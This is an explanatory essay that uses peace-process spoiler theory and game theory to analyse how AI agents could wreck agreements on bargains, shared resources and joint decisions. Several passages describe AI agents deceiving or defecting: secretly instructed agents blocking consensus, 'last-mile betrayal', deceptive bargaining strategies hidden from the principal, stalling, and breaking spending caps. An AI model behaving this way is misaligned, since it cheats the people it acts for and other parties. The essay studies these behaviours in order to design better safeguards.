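# Spoilers in agreements among AI agents, and what failed peace processes teach about managing them

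## What is a spoiler, and what would one be in a group of AI agents?

A spoiler is a party that acts to wreck or distort an agreement that others have made or are trying to make. The term comes from the study of civil wars, where a single armed faction has more than once brought down a settlement that other sides wanted. A similar problem can arise among AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a step, carry it out with software tools, observe the result and plan again. These agents can negotiate prices, share pools of computing credit and agree on joint answers, and one of them may be able to delay or corrupt what the rest are trying to do.

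### Spoilers and custodians in civil wars

The political scientist Stephen John Stedman, in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), defined a spoiler as a leader or party that sees the coming peace as a threat to its power, worldview or interests and uses "violence to undermine attempts to achieve it". One of his examples is Jonas Savimbi, whose movement, UNITA, signed a peace agreement in Angola in 1991. After losing a UN-monitored election the following year, UNITA went back to war, and about 300,000 people died.

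Stedman also held that spoilers exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement. Before then, a country may have rebels, bandits or terrorists, but they are not yet spoilers. By this test, South Africa had no peace process before 1990, when Nelson Mandela was released. After his release, the government and the African National Congress publicly committed themselves to negotiating. Stedman found it difficult to say whether Velupillai Prabakaran, the leader of the Tamil rebels in Sri Lanka, counted as a spoiler, because Indian diplomats claimed he had consented to the 1987 peace agreement but he never signed it.

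Peace agreements create opponents because the factions in a war rarely come to value peace at the same time, and those that do often disagree about the terms. Some factions would lose under any settlement. Stedman classified spoilers as limited, greedy or total, according to how much they want.

Stedman called the outsiders who oversee a peace agreement "custodians". A custodian may be an international organization, a single state or a loose group of interested governments. In the 1990s it was usually the United Nations; the exceptions were Bosnia and South Africa. The custodian has to work out whether a party is breaking its word out of fear, out of greed, or because it never meant to keep it, and then choose a response. It often has little power of its own. The UN's representative on the ground takes direction from the Security Council and depends on member states for leverage. Even so,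 Stedman concluded from five cases that the custodian's conduct was the crucial difference between spoilers that succeeded and spoilers that failed.

Among AI agents, the nearest thing to a custodian is whoever runs the setting where they interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the rules that bind all the agents in them. If one company runs every agent, it controls the whole system. A marketplace that admits agents from many companies can enforce terms of participation, though each company still governs its own agent. On the open internet, nobody has authority over everyone, so there is no custodian unless the participants create a substitute.

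### Three agreements that AI agents can make

The most familiar kind of agreement among AI agents is a bargain between agents that act for different principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" to mean the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each had a short interview about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget and an agent running on the company's Claude model. The agents advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any of them before the employees handed over the goods. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts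 for businesses.

An agent could prevent a deal by stalling until the other side gave up, or by lying about what its principal could deliver. It could also agree to a deal and then not carry it out. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over a series of dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. Project Deal was a poor place to look for such conduct because the buyers and sellers were colleagues and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

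Agents can also agree to limit their use of a shared resource. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for calling an outside software service. Each agent finishes its own task faster by spending freely, so the credits run out long before the daily reset and every task stops, including those of the agents that spent little. A pact would cap each agent's spending. A spoiler would exceed its cap, openly or in secret, and the pact would end once the others no longer saw any point in keeping to theirs.

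Language models have often failed at this kind of restraint without any spoiler among them. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents managed a simulated fishery, pasture and pollution problem. Even the best of the 15 models tested sustained the resource only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, but greater capability alone may not make newer ones behave better. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

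The third kind of agreement is a joint decision, where a group has to settle on one answer. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested a simple version of this. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50 and had no stake in which number won. In every round, each agent announced a number with a reason, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, and it failed if that did not happen within 50 rounds. Success meant that all the honest agents held the same number and that one of them had started with it.

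A spoiler can ruin a joint decision by steering the group to a bad answer or by keeping it from reaching any answer. In some runs, the experimenters planted agents with secret instructions to prevent agreement. Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way, including maliciously, "Byzantine". Groups with these planted agents mostly ran out of time before agreeing, and rarely settled on an invalid number.

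### Some terms from game theory

A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to a party, and a *fallback payoff* is what the party gets if there is no agreement. In Project Deal, one agent sold a folding bike for $65. If the bike was worth $40 to its owner, the owner's fallback payoff was $40, and the sale left the owner $25 better off. The fallback matters for spoilers because a party that does nearly as well without the deal loses little by wrecking it.

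The owner's $40 minimum is also *private information*, which one side knows and the other does not. Private information gives each side a reason to exaggerate, and if both exaggerate enough, they can miss a deal that would have suited them both. Some agents fail to guard theirs. The agent that bought the bike announced in its first post that it could spend up to $100.

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if no one does. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game that illustrates this. Suppose ten agents share a forest that holds at most 100 units of timber. In the first round, each agent can either hold back and cut 5 units or act selfishly and cut 10. If all ten hold back, the remaining 50 units grow back to 100 before the next round, so everyone can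 keep cutting 5 units indefinitely. If all ten cut 10, the forest is permanently gone after one round. Yet in any single round, an agent gets more by cutting 10, whatever the others do.

In general, when *c* out of *n* agents hold back, the harvest reduces a stock *S* to *S′* = *S* × *c*/2*n*. The stock then regrows to *S′* + 2*S′*(1 − *S′*/*k*), up to the forest's capacity *k*. With one greedy agent in ten, the forest shrinks from 100 units to 94.5 after the first round and, if no agent changes its behavior, levels off at about 86. It dwindles to nothing only if a third or more of the agents are greedy. In a group of ten, then, a lone spoiler leaves everyone else with less but cannot destroy the forest unless others copy it.

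The agents are in a *repeated game*, in which the same parties meet again and can respond to what happened before. Repetition can help an agreement last, because an agent that cheats now may be punished later. But it can also undermine an agreement. Hammond and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some learning agents responded to overuse of a shared resource by taking more themselves, which depleted it faster.

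The last idea is that it is hard to make a promise *credible*, meaning that others have good reason to believe it. A rebel army that disarms under a peace agreement has to trust the government not to attack once it is weak, and in a civil war no higher authority can hold the government to its word. Some scholars trace every breach of a peace agreement to this fear. Stedman thought that too generous, since some parties cheat because they want a better deal or want everything. Software agents have a similar problem. An agent can type "payment will follow on delivery" just as easily when it is false as when it is true, and the other agent may be unable to check.

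### What does not count as spoiling

Agreements among AI agents fail for many reasons other than sabotage. Berdoz and colleagues ran their number game 600 times with no malicious agent present, and only 41.6% of the runs ended in a valid agreement. The larger of their two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when its instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present. Both models were small and far weaker than the best available now, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the results show that a group's failure to agree is weak evidence of a spoiler.

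Incompetence can cost a principal as much as bad faith. In a parallel run of Project Deal, the same folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 instead of $65 because a weaker model represented the seller. The seller lost $27, although nobody had obstructed the deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, measures two other ways an agent can destroy value by bargaining badly, which are delaying and accepting terms that are worse for its principal than no deal. Delay is especially hard to interpret when looking for spoilers, because it may come from either an inept negotiator or a cunning one.

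Accidents happen even between agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules that had them pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without that training. Even a form field marked "deadline" can cause an accident between agents from different companies if each company uses the word differently.

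Honest disagreement is hard to separate from spoiling. An agent that refuses to sell below its principal's minimum is doing its job, and so is one that votes against an answer it has good reason to think is wrong. Newman and Richmond raise the same difficulty for peace talks in *Obstacles to peace processes*. They ask how to tell spoiling from a rational objection to unfair terms, and warn that calling a group a spoiler can itself be a tactic in the conflict.

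### Widening the definition

Stedman's definition requires violence, so it would exclude almost everything described above. Applying it to software means widening it to any deliberate obstruction or distortion of an agreement. Newman and Richmond's definition, written for human conflicts, is already nearly that broad. It covers "violence or other means" and includes parties that join a peace process to gain time or recognition with no serious interest in compromise.

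The wider definition is harder to apply because "deliberate" calls for a judgment about purpose, whereas an ambush can be observed directly. Experimenters can remove the doubt by writing the purpose into an agent's instructions, as Berdoz and colleagues did. Purpose is harder to establish outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may arrive at a deceptive bargaining strategy while it is running, without its principal having asked for one or knowing about it. The most workable reading is that obstruction is deliberate when it serves a goal the agent is pursuing, wherever that goal came from. Calling obstruction deliberate in this sense does not imply malice or an inner life.

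Civil wars differ from groups of AI agents in ways that limit how far any lesson applies. The comparison can still provide terms for the different ways of wrecking an agreement, and a record of what custodians tried when someone set out to wreck one, including the attempts that failed.

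## What kinds of spoilers are there, and is type the right thing to look at?

Stedman sorted spoilers by four things: whether they are inside or outside the agreement, how many there are, how much they want, and whether the obstruction comes from a leader or from the followers. How much a spoiler wants, which Stedman called its type, matters most to his theory because he thought each type needs a different response. Critics argue that type explains little, and that parties obstruct when they have the power to gain by it. If Stedman is right, someone running a group of AI agents has reason to find out what each agent wants. If the critics are right, they have reason to look at what each agent could gain by obstructing.

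### Position, number and locus

An *inside spoiler* signs the agreement but fails to honor it, while an *outside spoiler* doesn't sign and attacks it. Rwanda had both in 1993. President Juvénal Habyarimana signed the Arusha Accords, a power-sharing deal with a rebel army, and then delayed carrying them out. The CDR, a party of Hutu extremists, was excluded from the deal by a rebel veto and set out to destroy it from outside.

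Inside spoilers tend to work by stealth because they benefit from the agreement while it lasts. A faction that signed to grow stronger wants the process to continue until it has done so, so it must comply enough to seem sincere but not so much that it weakens its army. An outside spoiler doesn't need to seem sincere. Stedman says its favorite tactics are assassinating moderates, committing massacres when talks make progress, and allying with hardliners in the army and police.

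Software offers the same choice between open and hidden obstruction. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup system for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory, whose computers would store copies of one another's files. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, the others can use the signed promise as evidence against it. But a computer can also do harm within the rules. At one step of a protocol the paper discusses, a computer should pass on a request but may send a timeout message instead. If it always chooses the timeout, the group makes less progress, and the others will struggle to prove that any particular timeout was improper. Aiyer and colleagues call this "passive-aggressive". An AI agent in a pact could do much the same by asking for one more clarification in every round.

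The number of spoilers matters because a response to one can help another. In Rwanda, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless Habyarimana carried out the accords. Stedman judged that the threat put pressure on Habyarimana but also emboldened the CDR, which had good reason to want the peacekeepers gone.

The last dimension, which Stedman called the locus, is whether the leader or the followers are behind the obstruction. If the leader is responsible, a new leader may change the party's type. A settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of the government. If the followers are responsible, a new leader may face the same pressure as the old one. Habyarimana may have stalled because he feared his own supporters would attack him.

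For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is whether the obstruction comes from the principal's instructions or from the model. Replacing the model may solve the problem if the model started stalling on its own, but it will do little good if the principal ordered the stalling.

### The three types as payoffs

Stedman described the types in words, but they translate fairly well into payoffs. Let *x* be the share a deal offers a party, and *c* the loss that party expects from obstructing it. A *limited spoiler* has a fixed demand *d* and accepts any deal where *x* ≥ *d*. A *greedy spoiler* has a demand *d*(*c*) that rises as *c* falls, and it accepts when *x* ≥ *d*(*c*). A *total spoiler* would rather have no deal than any deal the others could offer, however large *x* is.

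Suppose a group of agents has to divide 100 computing credits, and all of them must agree to the split. One agent rejects an offer of 20 credits and stalls. The others raise the offer to 30.

If the agent is a limited spoiler, this may end the matter. Perhaps its principal has a single job to run, which needs 30 credits, and has no use for more. The agent accepts, and it would not ask for a 31st credit even if stalling carried no penalty. But Stedman stressed that a party may make heavy sacrifices for a limited goal, and this agent might hold out against an offer of 25 even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

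A greedy agent with a use for every credit would treat the same offer as encouragement. Suppose the delay from each round of stalling costs it the equivalent of 4 credits. At first it put the chance of winning 10 more credits by stalling at one half, for an expected gain of 5, so stalling was just worthwhile. Now that stalling has worked, it puts the chance at four fifths, for an expected gain of 8, and it holds out for 40. A penalty that raised the cost of stalling to 6 credits would have deterred the agent before the concession, but it wouldn't now. The agent will eventually stop because each concession leaves the others with less to give, but the less stalling costs, the more the agent will get before then.

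The total spoiler might be an agent whose principal is a competitor that would gain the equivalent of 120 credits if the group's project collapsed. No share of a 100-credit pool can match that, so the offer of 30 doesn't change the agent's goal. It might still accept the credits to use them for further sabotage. Stedman held that a total spoiler's commitments are always tactical in this way, and that concessions risk strengthening it.

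The translation fails on one point, deterrence. An agent that values collapse at 120 credits can still be deterred if the penalty is large enough. If the penalty for wrecking the project were 95 credits, the agent would gain only 25 by succeeding, and it would do better to take the 30. Stedman's total spoilers have goals that do not change and are largely insensitive to losses, so they call bluffs that a calculating party would heed. The closest concept in game theory is the *commitment type*, a player that always takes the same action whatever the others do. "Total" therefore covers parties that cannot be bought, whether or not they can be deterred.

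### How computer scientists sort participants

Aiyer and colleagues needed a typology for a different reason. Their backup service had no central authority to control what each computer did, and older models of such systems didn't account for both selfish owners and broken machines. Some treated every departure from the rules as a fault and assumed that only a limited number of computers would be faulty, which is wrong when every owner has a selfish reason to cheat. Other models assumed that everyone was selfish, and a single broken machine could disrupt a system designed that way.

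The BAR model, named for its Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants, allows for both problems. *Altruistic* participants follow the rules even when breaking them would benefit them. *Rational* participants break the rules if and only if they gain by it, according to a measure of gains and losses that the designers know. *Byzantine* participants may do anything, for any reason. In a group of *n*, the backup system tolerates up to (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine participants, or 166 in the dormitory of 500, even if all the others are rational rather than altruistic.

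A rational participant resembles a greedy spoiler in that both respond to what they stand to lose, but the greedy spoiler holds out for better terms, while the rational participant takes the terms as given and shirks. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational participants benefit from the service in the long run and do not collude, so they would classify three selfish agents who coordinate their cheating as Byzantine.

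A Byzantine participant resembles a total spoiler in that nobody can rely on winning it over. But the Byzantine category also includes crashed and misconfigured machines, which have no purpose. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models for cryptocurrencies, describes a later scheme that separates adversaries from merely faulty participants. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (2017) models servers that are even more like the competitor's agent in the example, because they act rationally but gain when the system fails.

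Whether the limited spoiler counts as rational or Byzantine in the BAR model depends partly on what the designers know. They can count it as rational if they know about its demand. Otherwise it is Byzantine, because Aiyer and colleagues include in that category any participant with aims the designers do not know. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) likewise notes that Byzantine conduct may be the pursuit of a goal outside the model's payoffs.

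The practical difference is larger. Stedman's custodian has to diagnose each spoiler before choosing a response, and a wrong diagnosis can be disastrous. The designers of a BAR system do not need to know which participants are Byzantine, as long as they are confident that there are not too many. To support that confidence, Aiyer and colleagues assume that a trusted authority controls who may join, so that one saboteur cannot pose as hundreds of members.

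### The case for looking at power and opportunity

The main objection to Stedman's types comes from Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, who published *The Perils of Profiling* in 2007, ten years after Stedman introduced them. *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student essay on E-International Relations, summarizes their argument. They hold that Stedman had the causation backwards, and that "the kinds of outcomes that are possible determine the type of spoiler." In their view, how far a party goes to obstruct peace depends mostly on how likely it thinks it is to change the situation by its own efforts, and how much risk it will take to do so. Any party can become greedy if conditions allow. The custodian should therefore assess the balance of power among the factions before considering their leaders' characters.

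Two agents with identical goals show how this could work. Each tries to get as many credits as it can from a pool of 100, and each has an offer of 30. Either could reject the offer and spend 20 credits trying to seize the whole pool, but it would gain nothing if the attempt failed. The stronger agent has a 60% chance of success, so an attempt is worth 60 − 20 = 40 credits on average, and the agent rejects the offer. The weaker agent has a 20% chance, so an attempt is worth 20 − 20 = 0 credits on average, and the agent accepts the offer.

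An offer of 45 would satisfy the stronger agent, and the two agents' behavior would be reversed if their chances of success were. It would therefore be wrong to label the stronger agent a total spoiler and the weaker one a limited spoiler, though someone who saw only their conduct might do so.

The example also shows the danger of inferring a party's type from what it ended up doing. If "total" just means that a party fought to the end, the label cannot explain why it did. Stedman classed RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, as limited, but a critic could say that he did so because it eventually disarmed and accepted an election defeat. Before then, people had called it "the Khmer Rouge of Africa", after the Cambodian movement known for its fanaticism.

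Evidence also suggests that goals change with circumstances. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, point out that support from emigrant communities helped the Tamil Tigers and the Irish Republican Army resist a settlement and let them adopt more ambitious goals than they otherwise might have. The essay from E-International Relations takes another example from the political scientist Marie-Joëlle Zahar. The Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat's attitude to the peace process with Israel shifted so often between 1993 and 2001 that it was hard to say whether he was a greedy spoiler or a total one.

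### Who gets called a spoiler

Another objection to the word "spoiler" is that the third parties who usually decide whom it applies to want a settlement and are not neutral about its contents. Newman and Richmond observe that international peace settlements tend to come as a package that includes elections, human rights guarantees and free markets. A group that resists any part of the package can look like an enemy of peace. They conclude that spoiling is "more an issue of tactics, not actors", since any party may do it at some stage.

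Other contributors to their book raise related problems. Karin Aggestam finds it hard to distinguish spoiling from competitive negotiation, or deliberate spoiling from spoiling that is only a side effect. Zahar argues that parties inside an agreement return to violence only when their reasons for accepting peace no longer hold. The way others carry out the agreement can remove those reasons. On that account, a party that seems to be revealing its true nature as a spoiler may be responding to how others have treated it.

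The objection also applies to AI agents, because some of their agreements deserve to fail. If ten sellers' agents settle on a common high price and one refuses to go along, the other nine would see it as a spoiler, but their customers would be grateful. The word "spoiler" is safer if it describes only a party's relation to a particular agreement and leaves open whether the agreement is good. The custodian still has to decide whether the agreement is worth protecting.

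### What Stedman could reply

Stedman would reply most directly to Greenhill and Major that his theory already allows for opportunity. He defines a greedy spoiler as one whose goals expand when costs and risks are low and contract when they are high. He also allowed that a greedy spoiler might begin with total goals and scale them back under pressure. The stronger and weaker agents in the example are both greedy in this sense.

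This reply works, but if every party that responds to its circumstances counts as greedy, hardly any change of behavior could be evidence against the typology. The dispute then narrows to whether some parties don't respond to opportunity. These would be limited spoilers that don't ask for more when they could get it, and total spoilers that keep fighting when their odds are poor.

One of Stedman's reasons for thinking that such parties exist is a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine losing a civil war and choosing between Mandela and Mao Zedong as the victor, or between Abraham Lincoln and Syria's Hafez al-Assad. The winner of a war has about as much opportunity as anyone ever gets, so if opportunity alone determined ambition, all winners would behave alike. But winners differ, and some have shared power or let their opponents live in peace.

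Changes of leader are another reason to think type matters. If a settlement becomes possible when one leader replaces another, the balance of power alone is unlikely to explain it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because leaders often lose office when a war is going badly, and then either the new leader or the shift in power could explain the settlement.

Stedman wrote that he judged each spoiler's type on "evidence of intentions at the time" rather than on the outcome. That is the right standard, but it is hard for others to check whether he met it, because he already knew how most of the cases had ended when he made the judgments. He also studied only five spoilers, of which two were total, two greedy and one limited.

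### What each view predicts for an AI agent

If type is what matters, an AI agent's conduct should follow from its goal, whether that goal came from its instructions or its training. An agent that aims to prevent agreement should obstruct whether the voting rule is strict or loose and whether the penalty is high or low. An agent with a fixed demand should stop once the others meet it, even if it could safely take more. The custodian would then do best to examine agents before admitting them.

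If opportunity drives spoiling, the same agent with the same instructions should cooperate in one setting and obstruct in another. A purchasing agent told only to get the best terms it can might cause no trouble where a majority decides, but hold out for concessions where a unanimity rule gives it a veto. Examining the agent beforehand would reveal nothing alarming, so the custodian would do better to look for rules that make obstruction profitable and change them.

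An experiment could separate these predictions more cleanly than any civil war. Researchers could give copies of one model a limited, greedy or total goal, then vary the penalty for obstruction and each copy's power to block a decision. If the copies with total goals kept obstructing as the penalty rose, and those with limited goals never raised their demands, Stedman's distinctions would be useful. If all the copies obstructed less as the penalty rose, the types would add little. The agents that Berdoz and colleagues added to their number game can't settle the question, because their secret instructions to prevent agreement made them total spoilers from the start.

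Custodians don't have to wait for the answer, because they can use both approaches together. Making obstruction unprofitable works on every agent that weighs gains against losses, including one whose type the custodian has misjudged. It does nothing about an agent that will obstruct whatever it loses by doing so, or one that is broken. The BAR model uses incentives for participants that respond to them, and sets a maximum number of other participants that the system must withstand.

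## How can one agent wreck a deal that the others want?

An agent can wreck a deal by withholding its consent when the rules require everyone's, by making the other parties distrust one another, or by cheating until the rest give up and cheat too. None of this takes much power, since one vote can block a decision that must be unanimous, and even an outsider with no vote can damage trust.

### When everyone has a veto

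Suppose 50 agents must all accept a plan before it can go ahead, and each independently has a 2% chance of blocking it. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the plan fails almost two times in three.

If each of *n* agents blocks a plan with probability *p*, the chance that they all agree is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2%, ten agents agree 82% of the time, but 100 agents agree only 13% of the time. For 50 agents to agree 95% of the time, each could block only about one plan in a thousand.

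The agents' motives don't change this arithmetic, because a saboteur, a crashed program and an agent with a sound objection all stop the plan.

The odds depend heavily on whether the agents block independently. If the 50 agents were copies of one model and always accepted or blocked together, the plan would succeed 98% of the time. Most real groups probably fall between these extremes. Requiring fewer votes helps when agents block independently, but not when they all block at once.

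A veto also lets each agent demand payment for its signature. Suppose the plan would leave the group 100 credits better off, and three agents each refuse to sign for less than 40. Their demands total 120 credits, so the plan fails, although all three would have preferred a smaller share to nothing.

In large groups, the right to refuse can prevent a deal even when nobody is trying to obstruct it. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) gives a short proof of a version of this result, which two other economists first published in 1990. Suppose a large group could buy something all its members would share, such as a database. Only the member itself knows what the database is worth to it, which may be nothing, and no member has to pay more than that. One member's stated value hardly affects whether the group goes ahead, so each has a reason to say the database is worth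 nothing to it and pay nothing. As the group grows, the average payment shrinks toward zero. If the cost per member stays the same, the chance that the group buys the database also shrinks toward zero.

### How an attack destroys trust

In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter used a game-theoretic model to explain why extremists succeed in ruining some peace processes but not others. The model includes a government, the moderate leaders of the side it has been fighting, and extremists on that side who oppose a settlement.

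Kydd and Walter later described the logic in words in *The Strategies of Terrorism*. The government and the moderates negotiate an agreement that requires both to lower their guard. The extremists then attack. The moderates may have tried hard to stop them, but the government can't easily see that and has to judge mainly by whether an attack happened. It revises its opinion of the moderates and either carries out the agreement or abandons it. If it goes ahead and the moderates break their word, it may be back at war in a worse position. Some Israelis feared this about the 1998 Wye accord, which required Israel to hand over another 13% of the West Bank.

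The government is unsure whether the moderates *want* to keep the agreement and whether they *can* control the extremists. Weakness can explain why the moderates failed to prevent an attack, but if the government thinks they are strong, it is more likely to conclude that they let the attack happen. The model's main result is therefore that extremists are most likely to succeed when the targeted side believes the moderates are strong.

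A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the point. Suppose the government puts the chance that the moderates are trustworthy at 0.7, and will go ahead only if that figure stays above 0.5. It expects an attack with probability 0.8 if the moderates are untrustworthy. If they are trustworthy and strong, it expects one with probability only 0.3, because they would stop most attempts. By Bayes' rule, its trust after an attack is

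0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21 / 0.45 ≈ 0.47,

and the deal dies. Now suppose that trustworthy moderates would be too weak to stop most attacks, so that the 0.3 becomes 0.7. The same attack lowers trust only to 0.49 / 0.73 ≈ 0.67, and the deal survives.

| The government believes that trustworthy moderates would be | Trust before | Trust after an attack | Trust after no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
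| Strong | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

If each attack counts as separate evidence, trust in the weak moderates would fall below 0.5 only after seven attacks in a row. But strong moderates gain more trust from a quiet period, as the last column shows, because the government would expect quiet from them if they were sincere. Weak moderates are also less useful partners, since they can't deliver much peace even when they want to.

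The threshold of 0.5 applies when the government would gain as much from an honored deal as it would lose from a betrayal. More generally, if it would gain *g* or lose *l*, the government should go ahead when its trust exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). If safeguards halved the loss from betrayal, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to one third, and the deal with the strong moderates would survive the attack.

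Kydd and Walter recommend measures that build trust or make the parties less vulnerable. Outside monitors can report what each side is doing, so the government relies less on whether an attack occurred when judging the other side. Outside enforcement can make cheating less worthwhile. An agreement can also limit how far the balance of power shifts, as in 1957, when Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to share the presidency.

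Companies whose AI agents work together could face the same problem. Suppose two companies agree to cap their agents' use of a shared pool of computing credits, and a rogue agent on one company's account overspends. If that company is known for controlling its agents tightly, the other has reason to suspect that it allowed the overspending. The other company would be less suspicious if the agent's owner had a history of malfunctions. A saboteur who wanted to end the pact would therefore do better to hijack an agent from the company known for tighter control.

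### The Oslo process as a test

*Sabotaging the Peace* applies the model to the Oslo process, which began in September 1993 when Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed their first accord. PLO leader Yasser Arafat promised to stop terrorism, and Israel promised to withdraw from Gaza and the West Bank city of Jericho. Hamas, an Islamist movement outside the PLO, opposed the accord and was, in Stedman's terms, an outside spoiler.

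If the model is right, Hamas should have attacked when agreements were close to being signed or taking effect. It should also have attacked before Israeli elections held while the Labor party, which favored the talks, was in power. The attacks should have done the most damage to the talks when Israelis thought Arafat was strong enough to prevent them.

The early attacks fit this explanation well. Hamas bombed Israeli targets in the weeks after the first accord, again in April 1994 before an agreement on Gaza and Jericho, and again that October before Israel signed a peace treaty with Jordan. None of these campaigns stopped the talks. Israelis expected little of Arafat at the time. Just before the first accord, most Israelis supported it, but three quarters thought it would lead to more violence. By 1994, only 35% believed the PLO could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho.

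Arafat looked much stronger after January 1996, when he won the first Palestinian presidential election with 88% of the vote. Hamas carried out three bombings between February 25 and March 3, and a fourth by another group, Islamic Jihad, brought the death toll to 57. Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply. In May, Labor lost power to Benjamin Netanyahu of the more hardline Likud party, who then delayed carrying out what Israel had already agreed to. Kydd and Walter argue that Israelis had concluded that Arafat could stop the attacks and chose not to.

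Hamas carried out ten attacks between July and October 1998, yet Netanyahu and Arafat signed the Wye accord on October 23. Arafat had not become weak, so the main result alone would have predicted that the attacks would succeed. *Sabotaging the Peace* points to other changes. Arafat had done more to prevent attacks, and Israeli support for the process had risen from 44% in August 1997 to 57%. The accord also made Israel's withdrawals depend on Palestinian security measures, which the US Central Intelligence Agency would monitor.

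All of these changes fit the model, since they raised Israelis' trust or reduced what Israelis stood to lose. But the model has so many factors that it could fit almost any outcome, and we can't tell from a handful of episodes how much each factor mattered. In the last episode, Hamas resumed its attacks in December 2000, and Labor lost the election two months later. By then, talks at Camp David had failed and a general Palestinian uprising had begun, so Labor might well have lost without the attacks.

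### What the model leaves unexplained

The political scientist Wendy Pearlman, in *Spoiling Inside and Out*, notes that two left-wing Palestinian factions also opposed the Oslo accords but did not attack. Wanting to stop an agreement is therefore not enough to make a group attack. Pearlman attributes the factions' restraint to their position among the Palestinians. One depended on PLO money that Arafat controlled, the other had split, and neither had much hope of winning the accords' opponents away from the Islamists. Hamas had its own funds and followers, so it could defy Arafat.

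On this account, Hamas was also fighting for a place in Palestinian politics. Its attacks showed Arafat that he couldn't safely ignore or crush it. It tended to attack when it expected Palestinians to approve. Hamas carried out its first suicide bombing inside Israel after a Jewish settler killed 29 worshippers at a mosque in Hebron in February 1994. The bombings of early 1996 came after Israel assassinated Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, and hundreds of thousands of Palestinians turned out to mourn him.

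Revenge might explain some of this timing better than a plan to influence Israeli opinion. *Sabotaging the Peace* cites data against this explanation from 1991 to 1995, when Israel tended to respond in kind to Palestinian behavior but the Palestinian side did not respond in kind to Israel's. This defense is weak for the most important case because the data end before Ayyash's death and combine Hamas with the PLO and every other Palestinian group.

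The two accounts even disagree about when Hamas was quiet. *Sabotaging the Peace* counts only two Hamas bombs from October 1994 to February 1996 and treats the lull as a sign that Hamas saw no point in attacking while Arafat looked weak. Pearlman counts five suicide bombings between October 1994 and August 1995.

Hamas was also divided. In 1995, its leaders in Gaza were moving toward a truce with Arafat's administration when its political bureau in Jordan effectively vetoed it. After the 1996 bombings, some of the Gaza leaders called the attacks a mistake. Pearlman suggests that different parts of Hamas may have used violence to settle who was in charge.

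The model is therefore better at explaining when an attack will damage trust than who will attack. This matters to a custodian because making an agreement more robust may discourage a spoiler that wants to break it up, but a spoiler competing with rivals on its own side may carry on even when the agreement is in no danger. An AI agent might likewise obstruct a deal with another company because it is competing for a budget with other agents within its own company.

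### How defection spreads

The lone greedy agent in the shared forest could not destroy it unless others copied its behavior. They might do so because many people, and some programs, are *conditional cooperators*, which cooperate only as long as others do. Economists usually study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, used these payoffs:

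| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 20 | 0 |
| Player defects | 30 | 10 |

Defecting earns a player 10 more points whatever its partner does, so a selfish player defects in a single round. But if both players defect, each gets 10 points instead of the 20 they would each get by cooperating.

When the game is repeated, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. In the experiment, each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted ten rounds on average. Suppose two players always face each other, and each will defect forever once the other has defected. A player who cooperates throughout can expect 10 × 20 = 200 points. A player who defects from the start can expect 30 points in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 120.

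This threat is weaker when players change partners every round, because a cheat may never meet its victim again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can still sustain cooperation if players who were not harmed also punish the cheat. This can work even when players know only what has happened to them and can't tell whom they are facing. In that case, a player who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on.

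Defection then spreads like a contagion. In a group of 14 that splits into random pairs each round, one defector causes its first partner to start defecting. Those two can cause two more to defect in the next round, and the whole group may be defecting after four rounds. A selfish player who understands this has a reason not to defect first, because others will eventually defect against it.

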